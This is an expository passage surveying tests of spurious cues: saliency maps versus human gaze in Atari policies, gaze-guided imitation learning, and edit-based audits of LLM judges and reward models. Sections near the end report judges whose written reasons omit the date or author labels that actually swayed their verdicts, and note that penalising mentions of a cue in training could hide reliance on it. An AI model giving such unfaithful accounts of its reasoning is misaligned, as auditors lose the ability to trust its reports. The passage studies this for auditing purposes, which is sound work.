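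Human gaze is measured independently of the policy, and comparing it with the policy's saliency map gives a number, which is better than asking people whether a heatmap looks right. If the policy learned without any gaze data, a close match would be surprising unless the policy and the person were both responding to what the task requires.

### Gaze maps and two measures of agreement

An eye tracker records a series of points on the screen. Researchers turn these into a map by placing a bell-shaped blob on each point, adding up the blobs and scaling the total to one. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used recordings of people playing Atari games. Each blob had a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, or about 1.4 cm on the players' screen. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so players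 had time to look at everything they needed.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues add fainter, wider blobs for gaze points from the frames just before and after the current one, because people remember what they have just seen and tend to look next at things that are about to matter. In the Atari maps, a gaze point three frames away has 34% of the weight of a current one.

Policies get into situations that good human players never reach, so there is no human gaze to compare with. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict where a person would look, given four successive frames. The "human" map in their study is therefore also an estimate. On recordings the network had not seen, its maps had a correlation of 0.562 with real gaze. The researchers made the policy's map with the blurring method from the previous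 section and again scaled it to sum to one.

They compared the maps with two measures. If h_i is the human map's share in region i, and p_i is the policy map's share, these are

> correlation = Σ (h_i − h̄)(p_i − p̄) / √( Σ (h_i − h̄)² · Σ (p_i − p̄)² )
>
> KL = Σ h_i log(h_i / p_i)

where h̄ and p̄ are the average shares. The correlation is 1 for maps that rise and fall together and 0 for unrelated ones. It counts a region that only the policy's map highlights as an error, just like a region that only the person looked at. KL is 0 for identical maps and grows when the policy's map gives little weight to places where people look. A region that nobody looks at has h_i = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. Guo and colleagues included KL because people can keep track of things without looking at them, so a policy should not lose marks for using a region that people happened not to look at.

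### Six Atari games

Guo and colleagues trained 540 policies on six games by reinforcement learning (trial and error with the game score as the reward). None of the policies received gaze data. On 100 frames from each game, the average correlation between the policies' maps and predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after.

They also saved the policies at several points in training and checked whether those that matched human gaze more closely scored higher. For comparison, they repeated this with two maps not based on human gaze. One showed motion between frames, and the other showed how much each spot stands out by its colour, brightness and edges.

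| Map compared with the policy's map | Correlation between match and game score, match measured by correlation | The same, match measured by KL |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 0.813 | 0.790 |
| Motion | 0.404 | 0.251 |
| Spots that stand out | −0.258 | −0.688 |

(The signs for KL are reversed, so a positive number always means that a closer match went with a higher score.)

This is good evidence that training on score alone moves a policy's map towards the places people look, and that neither motion nor eye-catching graphics explains the change. It is much weaker evidence that a policy whose map matches human gaze uses the right features. The untrained policies had not learned to use any features, yet their maps already had more than half of the final correlation with human gaze. That final correlation was also only 0.320, whereas the maps of policies trained from different random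 starting values had an average correlation of 0.924 with one another. The trained policies therefore had much in common that they did not share with people.

The 0.813 correlation between gaze match and score is also hard to interpret, because both rise during training, and anything else that rises during training would correlate with score too. Guo and colleagues partly address this by comparing finished policies from other learning algorithms, where the correlation averaged 0.631 over five games. But they measured every score in the game the policy had trained on. A spurious cue that works in that game would also raise the score, so a high score doesn't show that the policy avoids such cues.

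### A close match with the cue in the map

Suppose a driver's view has five regions, which contain, in order, the traffic light, the crossing, the car ahead, the brake light on the dashboard and an empty patch of sky. The table compares one human gaze map with three policies.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 (brake light) | Region 5 (sky) | Correlation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
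| Human gaze | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Policy A | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.105 |
| Policy B | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.975 | 0.105 |
| Policy C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.275 |

Policy A's map has a correlation of about 0.975 with the human map, far above anything in the Atari study, even though a tenth of it is on the brake light. In each of the first three regions, the human share divided by the policy's share is 1/0.9, so the KL divergence is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. Both values are the same for policy B, which puts that 10% on the sky instead, because the driver looked at neither region.

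Policy C's map lies entirely within the three proper regions, but their ranking in the map differs from the driver's, and it scores well below policy A on both measures. Someone choosing between the two by gaze match would pick policy A, whose map includes the brake light.

The two measures also cannot show whether the brake light decides the action. Policy A's map could come from blur scores of 4.5, 2.7, 1.8, 1.0 and 0. The blur score is half the squared change in the policy's raw scores, so if only the score for "brake" changes, blurring region one moves it by 3.0 and blurring the brake light moves it by about 1.4. The brake light therefore makes up a tenth of the map but changes the score nearly half as much as region one does. A drop of 1.4 would change the action in a frame where "brake" leads "continue" by 1, but blurring any one region would not change it in a frame where "brake" leads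 by 5. The map and its match with gaze are the same in both frames.

### Where gaze and use come apart

The example assumes that the policy's saliency map is accurate, and it may not be. Maps of Clark and colleagues' networks gave extra importance to watermarks that the networks had not learned to use as a cue. If a map highlights some things regardless of what the policy learned, whether it matches human gaze may have nothing to do with the policy's decisions. Guo and colleagues describe saliency maps as exploratory and recommend using them to form hypotheses, then changing the game to test those hypotheses.

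Even an accurate map of what a policy uses could match human gaze fairly well just because both are concentrated near the middle of the screen. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) scored how much several kinds of map overlapped with predicted human gaze, where 1 means chance. Maps of the regions needed to predict a policy's actions scored 3.25 on average. A plain blob in the middle of the screen scored 2.92, because much of the action in these games happens there.

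There is a similar reason for caution in the results of Saran and colleagues, who compared human gaze on each of six games with maps from policies that played the same game or one of the others. The policy that played the same game always had the lowest KL divergence, but on Phoenix its KL was 3.55, only slightly below the 3.59 of a policy that played Ms. Pac-Man. The Ms. Pac-Man maps were fairly close to the gaze on every game, probably because they were spread out, and KL mainly penalizes maps that put almost no weight where people looked.

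#### Using something without looking at it

Players remember how many lives they have left and only occasionally check. Guo and colleagues found that this affected the match with human gaze when they varied the discount factor, which controls how much a policy values later rewards compared with immediate ones. The match was closest at 0.9. At higher values, the policies' maps in the submarine game Seaquest highlighted the oxygen bar, which matters in the long run but people seldom look at. The poorer match there does not mean the policies were using a spurious cue, although the policy trained at 0.9 scored 15% higher than the one trained at the usual 0.99.

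Krauss and Yairi tested more directly whether the places people look contain enough information to play. They trained policies that could see only about 16% of the picture. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a policy with the full view scores 1, policies restricted to regions of predicted gaze scored 0.52. Policies restricted to regions that help predict a player's next action scored 1.10, which is not significantly different from 1. The masks built from gaze, and perhaps gaze itself, left out information the policies needed.

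#### Looking in the right place and acting wrongly

A match with human gaze is not sufficient either. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before the policy lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the match was worse in these frames than in ordinary ones, and in one example the map did not highlight an enemy a person would have watched. But in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the match was better in these frames than usual. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, the map highlighted Pac-Man and the nearest ghost, where a person would look, and the policy still steered into the ghost.

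They use this contrast to sort failures into bad perception and bad decisions, which is a sensible way to decide what to investigate. It also means that a policy can match human gaze more closely and still behave worse.

#### A cue in the place where people look

Gaze marks a location, and one location can hold both a proper feature and a spurious one. A driver watches a zebra crossing for pedestrians. If a policy brakes whenever painted stripes appear, a map of the image regions it relies on would also highlight the crossing and closely match the driver's gaze. Drivers also look near the brake light on the dashboard when they check their speed.

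Other cues, such as the length of an answer, have no location. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that a policy can also learn to copy the expert's previous action from a sequence of frames, and that their use of gaze does not address this problem.

### Readers' gaze and language models

*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) makes the same comparison for text, using the time 12 people spent on each word as they read film reviews to judge their sentiment and Wikipedia sentences to find relations between the people and things mentioned. It compares these times with attention flow, the method that treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes, in several transformers.

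The correlations were around 0.6 for film reviews, well above those in the Atari study. But on those reviews, each word's rarity in English matched reading times better than any transformer did. People spend longer on rare words whatever they are reading for. Training BERT on the task did not bring its attention closer to the gaze of people doing that task. On 48 sentences that people read both with and without a task, BERT's correlation was 0.69 with ordinary reading and 0.62 with reading for the task.

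Brandl and colleagues then checked whether a ranking that matches gaze also picks out the words a model needs. They gave versions of BERT trained on each task a few words at a time, starting with the most important according to each ranking, and tracked the probability of the correct answer. The rankings that best identified the words BERT needed came from two small networks trained only on the task, and these rankings matched human gaze much less well than the transformers' attention did.

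In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they chose the better of two chatbot answers. They compared the readers' gaze with attention in several models, including three reward models, which are trained to make the same kind of judgment. The ordinary pretrained version of Llama 3.1 generally matched the readers better than a reward model built on it. BERT models, which were not trained to judge answers, matched them better than the newer language models did. If matching gaze showed that a judge uses the right features, training a model to judge should have improved the match.

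Wu, Ma and colleagues studied backward eye movements, which readers make to recheck earlier words (*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, 2026). Using data from 52 readers and 148 sentences, they fitted a statistical model to predict these movements from a language model's attention weights. In two of three model pairs, the weights of the model also trained on images predicted the movements better than those of its text-only relative, even though both received only text. The result shows that the weights contain information about how people reread. The study did not measure what either model uses to produce an answer, so the result isn't evidence about that.

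### Training a policy towards gaze

Researchers can also use human gaze as a training signal to change what the policy learns. The claim to test is then that this training reduces the policy's reliance on spurious cues.

Saran and colleagues trained policies to copy human players and added a penalty based on gaze. For each frame, the policy minimises

> (1 − α) · (−log P(player's action)) + α · Σ h_i log(h_i / f_i)

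where f_i is region i's share of the activity in the network's last convolutional layer, and α sets the balance between the two goals. The second term is KL again, so the network pays a penalty if it has little activity where the player looked. With 15 minutes of recorded play per game, these policies scored higher than ordinary copying policies in 19 of 20 games.

After such training, a match between the network's activity and human gaze is no longer surprising, because the penalty rewarded it. Saran and colleagues recognise this and also made blur maps of whole networks. These maps matched gaze in an example from Breakout but missed one of the two places the player was watching in Ms. Pac-Man. When Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to gender words, their networks learned to use those words with very little attention. A gaze penalty could similarly move most of a network's activity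 to the right places but leave a little on the cue, which may be enough for the network to keep using it.

#### The assumption behind GABRIL

Banayeeanzade and colleagues' method, GABRIL, penalises the squared difference between the gaze map and the network's activity. They state the assumption that would justify it. With s for everything that ought to affect the action, t for everything else and g for the expert's gaze, they assume

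> P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

for any values of t and t′. In words, changing the spurious cue does not change where the expert looks. They then prove that a policy is robust to the cue if, in addition, the network's internal representation can be recovered completely from the gaze map. The argument is short. The gaze map contains nothing about the cue, the representation contains nothing beyond the gaze map, and the action depends only on the representation.

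Neither condition holds in practice, as they acknowledge. Experts get distracted, and a flashing dashboard light may well draw their gaze. The second condition fails by design, because a policy needs to know more than where to look. A gaze map can show that the expert watched the traffic light, but not what colour it was. A representation with room for the colour also has room for the cue, so the proof no longer applies. The proof explains why the method might help, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

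#### Scores in games with a planted cue

Both groups ran that experiment by printing the player's previous action on each frame, a planted cue that de Haan and colleagues had used. Players often repeat an action, so a policy that copies the printed one fits the recordings well. When that policy plays by itself, it keeps repeating its own last move.

The two studies' published scores show how much worse each kind of policy performed when it trained on frames with the action printed on them instead of clean frames.

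| Study | Games | Average loss without gaze training | Average loss with gaze training | Games where the gaze-trained policy kept a larger share of its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saran and colleagues | 20 | 48% | 34% | 11 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | 15 | 30% | 22% | 13 |

Saran and colleagues also report that, with the printed action present, gaze-trained policies outscored ordinary ones by an average of 571%. That figure comes mostly from one game, Hero, where the ordinary policy fell from 13,255 points to 110 and the gaze-trained one from 19,023 to 10,038. Without Hero, the average is about 100%. The gaze-trained policies' smaller average loss in the table also depends heavily on one game, Enduro, where the gaze-trained policy went from 4.2 points to 8.3 when the printed action was added. Without Enduro, the gap between the two kinds of policy shrinks from 14 percentage points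 to about 6. This is modest evidence that their penalty reduces reliance on the cue, since 8 of the 20 games went the other way.

GABRIL's results are more consistent. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also trained eight policies per game for each method and tested each policy with 100 random seeds, so lucky training runs should matter less. They tested Saran and colleagues' penalty too, using new recordings of human play. In the games with the printed action, GABRIL improved on ordinary copying by an average of 27.1%, compared with 0.8% for the penalty and 11.3% for OREO, which hides random objects during training and uses no gaze.

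It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from gaze in particular. Saran and colleagues replaced the gaze maps with motion maps for one type of policy, in games without the printed action. With 300 minutes of recordings, gaze raised scores by an average of 344% and motion by 213%. Without Centipede, which accounts for most of both figures, the averages are about 101% for gaze and 108% for motion. Neither group reports testing gaze maps from the wrong frames in the confounded games, which would show whether the benefit depends on where the expert was looking at that moment.

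Outside games, *Gaze-directed Vision GNN for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Medical Image* (2024) uses radiologists' gaze in the same way, to steer a classifier towards signs of disease. It reports better results than earlier methods on two public datasets. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL in a driving simulator, where it improved on ordinary copying by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. They chose driving tasks that seemed likely to cause causal confusion, but did not change one cue at a time, so the gains could also come from better driving in general.

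The Atari scores are better evidence about the cue because the researchers knew what they had added and compared each method with and without it. The scores also show that GABRIL did not remove the problem. Its training pushed the policies' activity towards where experts look, but the policies still lost about a fifth of their score when the printed action was present.

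## The view that only changing the input counts: tests of judges and reward models

A claim that a model relies on a cue is a claim about what the model would do if the cue were different. The direct way to check it is to change the cue, run the model again and compare the outputs. Some people who audit judges and reward models think only this kind of test counts as evidence.

Changing only the input also requires no access to the model's internals, which the owners of many leading judges keep private. It works for cues that a heatmap can't show, such as length or a confident tone. It can also tell apart judges whose records look identical, like the length-driven judge L and the judge that counts headings, because the auditor decides which answers get the cue.

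### How to run the test

Suppose an auditor suspects that a judge favours answers with a recent date, so she collects 100 questions with two answers each.

1. She sends each pair to the judge twice, changing only the labels. In the first run, answer 1 has the label "2025" and answer 2 has "1950". In the second run, she swaps the labels. The quality of the answers is the same in both runs.
2. She keeps the answers in the same order while she swaps the labels, so that a preference for the first slot affects both runs. Then she repeats everything with the answers in the opposite order, in case the labels matter more in one slot.
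3. She tries a placebo, an edit of the same form that should not matter, such as a meaningless reference number. If the placebo moves the verdicts as much as the date does, the judge is reacting to the presence of a label and not to the date.
4. She sends identical requests several times and counts how often the verdict changes anyway.

Let v_i(a, b) be 1 if the judge picks the first answer of pair i when the first answer has label a and the second has label b, and 0 if it picks the second. Two averages over the n pairs are useful:

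> D = (1/n) Σ [ v_i(new, old) − v_i(old, new) ]
>
> F = (1/n) Σ | v_i(new, old) − v_i(old, new) |

D is the net shift towards the newer label, and F is the share of verdicts that flip. If 20 of 100 verdicts flip towards the new label and 20 towards the old one, D is 0 and F is 40%. Random noise raises F but does not bias D, so F is only meaningful when compared with the flip rate for identical requests. The standard error of D is about √((F − D²)/n), and the 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors on each side.

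### Labels that name an author or a date

A label giving an answer's author or date is about the cleanest cue to change, because the answer itself stays the same word for word. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, using 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench benchmark. The labels, all invented, gave a date (1950 or 2025) or an author (a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source).

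GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other was labelled 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answers 42% of the time. The study calls this 30-point difference the verdict shift rate. The rate was 16 points for Gemini on the same questions, and 16 and 4 points for the two judges on stories. Author labels usually had smaller effects. On ELI5, GPT-4o shifted by 7 points towards answers labelled "human" over those labelled "unknown", and by 18 points towards "expert" over "unknown".

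The study defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip (F), but it reports differences between selection rates (D). Selection rates of 72% and 42% could result from anywhere between 30 and 86 flips in 100 pairs. The researchers ran each condition once, with the judges set to always choose the most likely next word, and gave no error bars.

The standard error formula provides some of this missing information. With 30 flips, the 95% interval for the date effect is about 21 to 39 points, and with 86 flips it is about 13 to 47. Either way, GPT-4o relied on the date. The 7-point preference for "human" is less certain. If only seven verdicts flipped, all in the same direction, the interval is about 2 to 12 points, but with 20 flips it is about −2 to 16. Still, all twelve comparisons among "human", "language model" and "unknown" lean in the order the researchers report, with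 human first and unknown last, which would be unlikely if the labels had no effect.

Swapping the labels was essential because GPT-4o chose the first story in 61% to 78% of pairs under every labelling. With a single labelled run, whichever label came first would have appeared to have a strong effect on its choices.

One set of Gemini's figures does not fit the reported order. When the first story was labelled "unknown", Gemini chose the second story 21% of the time if it was labelled "human" and 47% of the time if it was labelled "language model". Changing one label therefore favoured the "language model" label, even though swapping both labels favoured "human". Perhaps the words "language model" anywhere in the prompt changed how Gemini treated the two positions. An effect measured by swapping labels may not hold for other changes to the same labels.

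#### More judges and more labels

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The largest shifts were on stories, where Claude 3 Haiku moved 71 points towards the recent date and Qwen3-235B moved 74 points towards the "educated" author. Averaged over all judges and labels, the shift was about 23 points on stories and 18 on ELI5.

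Gender labels moved the verdicts by between −6 and +4 points, and ethnicity labels also had small effects in both directions. The study concludes that the judges are effectively insensitive to these labels, but it again reports net shifts, which show only that the judges did not favour one group much on average over these pairs. A judge that favoured the female label on some stories and the male label on others could produce the same figures.

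These experiments show that the judges rely on the labels, but whether the labels are spurious is a separate judgement. A 1950 date on an answer about medicine is a fair reason for suspicion, and a judge that cannot check a claim might sensibly trust an expert. It is harder to see why a 2025 date should make a story better, so Claude 3 Haiku's 71 points are better evidence of a fault than GPT-4o's 30 on factual questions. The results also apply only to prompts that state the author or date outright. A developer whose prompts never contain such labels can't use these results to predict how the judge would treat an old-fashioned writing style.

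### True labels, flipped labels and placebos

Swapping two labels shows that they matter, but not whether one label helped or the other hurt. For that the auditor needs a run without labels. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, include one among five conditions:

- Blind: the judge sees two summaries of a document without labels.
- Truth: labels state which summary came from a language model and which from an older program that copies sentences out of the document.
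- Flip: the same labels, exchanged.
- Placebo: a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- Reveal-After: the judge gives a verdict with the flipped labels, then sees the true ones and gives another.

Language models often write better summaries than the older programs, so a preference for the language model's work could be deserved. Most of the tests therefore used two paraphrases by the same language model and labeled one of them as the older program's work. The judges were five open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the order of the summaries was random.

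The main measure compares verdicts in each labelled condition with those in Blind. It is the share of changes that go towards the summary the label favours, rather than towards the other summary or a tie. With a plain prompt, this share was 1.00 for all five judges under Truth and about 0 under Flip. Under Placebo, it was about 1.00 for three judges.

If the judges had been responding to what the labels said, swapping the labels should have moved the verdicts the other way, and the ratio under Flip should also have been high. Together with the placebo result, this suggests that much of the effect came from the presence of a label rather than its content. A study with only the Blind and Truth conditions would have reported a clear preference for language models.

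The ratio doesn't measure how large a shift was. If only one verdict in a hundred changed, and it changed towards the favoured summary, the ratio would still be 1.00. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds, so it is hard to rule out that some of the ratios are based on only a handful of changed verdicts.

In Reveal-After, the judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases once they saw the true labels. These rates may overstate how much the judges rely on the labels, because a second request can also prompt a change by implying that the first answer was wrong. The matching control would be to ask again with the labels unchanged.

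A different prompt reduced the rate of changed verdicts to between 5% and 22%. It made the judge first write notes with quotations from the texts, then score the summaries using only those notes. When the judges saw no labels, they called 82% to 94% of the equal pairs a tie with this prompt, but almost none with the plain prompt. Some of the vulnerability to labels may therefore have come from judges picking a winner in equal pairs.

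### What a judge's silence about a cue shows

In both studies, Marioriyad's group also asked the judges for a short reason and measured the share of reasons that mentioned the label, which they call the cue acknowledgment rate. In the 2025 study, this rate was zero for both judges, on both datasets and with every label. The judges instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

On ELI5, at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts flipped when the date labels on the two answers were swapped. The answers themselves stayed the same, but in each of these cases GPT-4o mentioned the labels in neither of the reasons it gave. Except where a flip was due to noise, those reasons were unfaithful, and someone who audited GPT-4o by reading them would have missed the effect of the dates.

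The useful figure is the acknowledgment rate among the verdicts that flipped, because a faithful judge need not mention a label that didn't affect its verdict. If only 30 of 100 verdicts depended on the labels, silence about the date may have been accurate for the other 70, so a rate of zero across all 100 doesn't mean that every reason was unfaithful.

The 2026 study found every combination of shifting and mentioning:

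| Judge and label, on ELI5 | Shift in verdicts (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, date | 30 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, date | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, ethnicity | −3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o, gender | 2 | 0% |

GPT-4o's reasons mentioned neither a label that shifted its verdicts nor one that barely did. Qwen3-235B's reasons often mentioned the date, which it relied on, but they mentioned ethnicity nearly as often, even though ethnicity caused almost no net shift. A reason can name a label just to identify an answer, so a mention doesn't show that the judge relied on the label. How often a judge's reasons mention a label also depends on the task. Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons on ELI5 and in none on stories, although its verdicts shifted by 37 points on ELI5 and 31 on stories.

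A judge's failure to mention the date also doesn't show that it is hiding something. The prompt called for a choice and then a reason why the chosen response was better, which invites a comment on that response's content. Language models write from left to right, so a judge that followed this format had already written its choice when it began to explain it. An auditor could ask the judge directly what influenced its choice, but that answer would need testing too.

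Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is different, because it can affect the answer. But a developer could make this reasoning unreliable as evidence by penalising the model in training for mentioning the cue.

When researchers penalised a classifier for attending to gender words, its attention to them fell to almost nothing, but it kept using them. Penalising a model for mentioning a cue could likewise stop it from mentioning the cue without stopping it from relying on it. A model's failure to mention a cue is therefore weaker evidence that it doesn't rely on the cue if its training penalised such mentions, and an auditor may not know whether the training did so.

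### Cues woven into the text

Researchers can't change an answer's length without changing its words, so one approach is to add material that should be worthless. Tapwal and colleagues padded one of two summaries with redundant sentences. With the plain prompt, this moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary. When the prompt told judges to first assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the shift was 9% to 14%, even though conciseness was one of the criteria. In a separate test, making one summary sound more confident without changing its facts produced shifts of about the same size.

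Padding makes a text repetitive as well as longer. A judge that rewards length and penalizes repetition might therefore show no shift. If the padded summary gains, an auditor can conclude that the judge rewards padding, but the absence of a gain doesn't show that the judge ignores length.

#### Making the same edit to both answers

Another approach is to edit both answers and check whether the judge still prefers the same one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. If an edit makes both answers equally ugly, their scores may drop but their ranking should stay the same.

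The most revealing edit exploited a flaw in the benchmark's mathematics questions. Every correct solution put its final answer in a box made with the typesetting language LaTeX, and every wrong one put it under the heading "Answer", so a reward model could get full marks by detecting the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics alone, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. For the model that scored 73%, format decided the ranking in over a fifth of the pairs, but the model still ranked most pairs correctly after the swap.

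Most of their other edits support a weaker conclusion. Accuracy also fell when they introduced typing errors or replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, but these edits make the text harder to process and unlike what the models trained on. The lower accuracy shows that the models are brittle, but doesn't identify a cue they rely on. Swapping the formats does identify one, because it reverses one specific association and adds nothing strange to the text.

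#### Rewriting twice

Developers often want to know how length or tone affects the scores of ordinary answers, without padding or typing errors. They can ask a language model to change only that attribute of an answer, but the model will usually change other things too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change nothing else. Their method, RATE, rewrites the answer a second time to account for these extra changes.

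Suppose a reward model gives a short answer a score of 1.0, and a language model then rewrites the answer to be longer. The long version scores 1.5, but some of the 0.5 increase may come from tidier grammar and smoother style rather than length. To estimate how much, we have the language model shorten the long version back to the original length. This second rewrite scores 1.3, which is 0.3 more than the original answer, so the estimated effect of length is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

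For an answer that starts out short, RATE computes

> R(long rewrite) − R(short rewrite of the long rewrite)

where R is the reward model's score. For an answer that starts out long, it makes a short rewrite first, lengthens that, and again subtracts the short version's score from the long one's. The original's score drops out in both cases, so every comparison is between two texts that the language model has already tidied.

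Film reviews with added typos show how a second rewrite corrects for unintended changes in the first. One review began with a vowel, contained many typos and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two texts suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

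Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right average under two assumptions. The first is that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction. For example, lengthening a text must tidy it in the same way as shortening it. The second is that these side effects add the same amount to the score whether the text is long or short.

The first assumption is plausible for typos but less so for length. A model that lengthens an answer may add an example, and a model that shortens it may take the example out again. The example then appears only in the long version, so RATE's estimate for length includes the example's value. The 0.2 above is the effect of lengthening as this rewriter does it, which may not be the effect of length alone. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly defines the attribute, and advise reading the rewrites to check what changed.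 The second pass may also tidy the text further. If that tidying raised the score by another 0.1, the second rewrite would score 1.4, and the estimate for length would be 0.1 instead of 0.2.

The second assumption fails when cues interact. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four versions of an answer:

| | Short | Long | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant tone | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
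| Confident tone | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

If the original answers are hesitant and the rewriter makes everything sound confident, RATE will compare 2.0 with 1.2 and report an effect of 0.8. That is the correct effect for confident answers, but four times the effect for the original ones.

Even with these limits, RATE is much better than comparing average scores. It is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

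### Screening first, then editing

Each of these tests starts with a cue that someone already suspects. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues in text classification and then tests those it finds. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short programs, such as a check for the word "never" in the second sentence. These programs can run on every example, so a statistical test can identify the patterns associated with a label.

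The next step is to screen the classifier on counter-evidence cases, where the cue is present but the label it usually goes with is wrong. If "never" usually accompanies "contradiction", these cases are pairs of sentences that contain "never" but don't contradict each other. The screen compares how often the classifier predicts "contradiction" for these pairs with how often it does so when the cue is absent. A classifier that relies on the cue should predict "contradiction" more often when the cue is present. Like checking a judge on pairs where the shorter answer is better, this screen can't rule out that another feature, one that accompanies "never", causes the errors.

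For cues that pass the screen, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, the label had survived in 94. The effect of the cue is the average change in the probability the classifier gives to the associated label:

> Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

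A cue counts as confirmed if removing it lowers this probability by more than a set threshold and the change is statistically significant.

On pairs of sentences, the test confirmed nine of ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT with more training. The results were the same across three random seeds. Three cues for "contradiction" affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both had learned from the same examples. One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by about ten in the data, but the test didn't confirm that either model relied on it. So even a strong association in the training data doesn't show that a model uses the cue.

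The test confirmed none of the thirteen film-review cues that had enough examples to test. All were words strongly associated with positive or negative reviews, and removing them changed the average probability by less than one percentage point. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result because sentiment words are central to the task. But the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment. If an edit replaces "awful" with "dreadful", a classifier that only counts unpleasant words will give the same answer. The result shows that the classifier doesn't depend on those particular words, but not whether it relies on sentiment vocabulary in general.

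UNMASK also removes cues from texts that have them, so it measures roughly whether a cue is necessary for the prediction. It would miss a cue that changes the prediction only when added to a text with no other evidence for the label. The screen offers some protection because it uses cases where the rest of the text supports a different label, but it can only discard cues before the edits begin.

### Overlapping cues in reward models

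When a text contains several cues, UNMASK normally removes them together and attributes the combined effect to each one. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat Δp as an upper bound on each cue's contribution. On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten cues passed when an edit could remove several at once. When each edit could remove only one cue, one of the ten no longer passed for BERT.

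Overlap is normal in the data used for reward models. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on RewardBench 2, a successor to the benchmark with the boxed answers, and found that preferences were associated with length, lists, headings and apologetic refusals. They did not test a reward model on these cues, so the finding applies only to the data.

Lamparth and colleagues found a less obvious overlap in 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. On this data, a reward model that gave higher scores for siding with the user and ignored length would seem to favor short answers. One that gave higher scores both for siding with the user and for length might seem unaffected by length.

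An auditor needs all four versions of an answer to separate two such cues, as in the table of tones and lengths above. Changing only the length shows the effect of length at one level of flattery, and that effect may differ at another.

Overlap also complicates attempts to fix a reward model. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) criticises earlier methods for dealing with one shortcut at a time. Its method penalises the correlations between the reward and several features together, such as length, tone and flattery. The paper reports that the improved reward model was more accurate on unfamiliar data and that language models trained with it depended less on shortcuts. But the penalty covers only features someone has listed, and if two cues cancel out, the reward can depend on a feature while barely correlating with it.

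The length penalty that made a language model overconfident shows what can go wrong with an unlisted feature. Lamparth and colleagues compared no penalty with two strengths of penalty, using four random seeds for each. From no penalty to the heaviest one, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the correction worked.

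Training without the penalty had left confidence and trivia accuracy where they started, so the penalty caused the change. The comparison is weaker evidence that the reward model relies on confidence than it is about the penalty's effect, because nobody held an answer fixed and changed only its tone. The shorter answers may have lost their hedges because hedges take up space.

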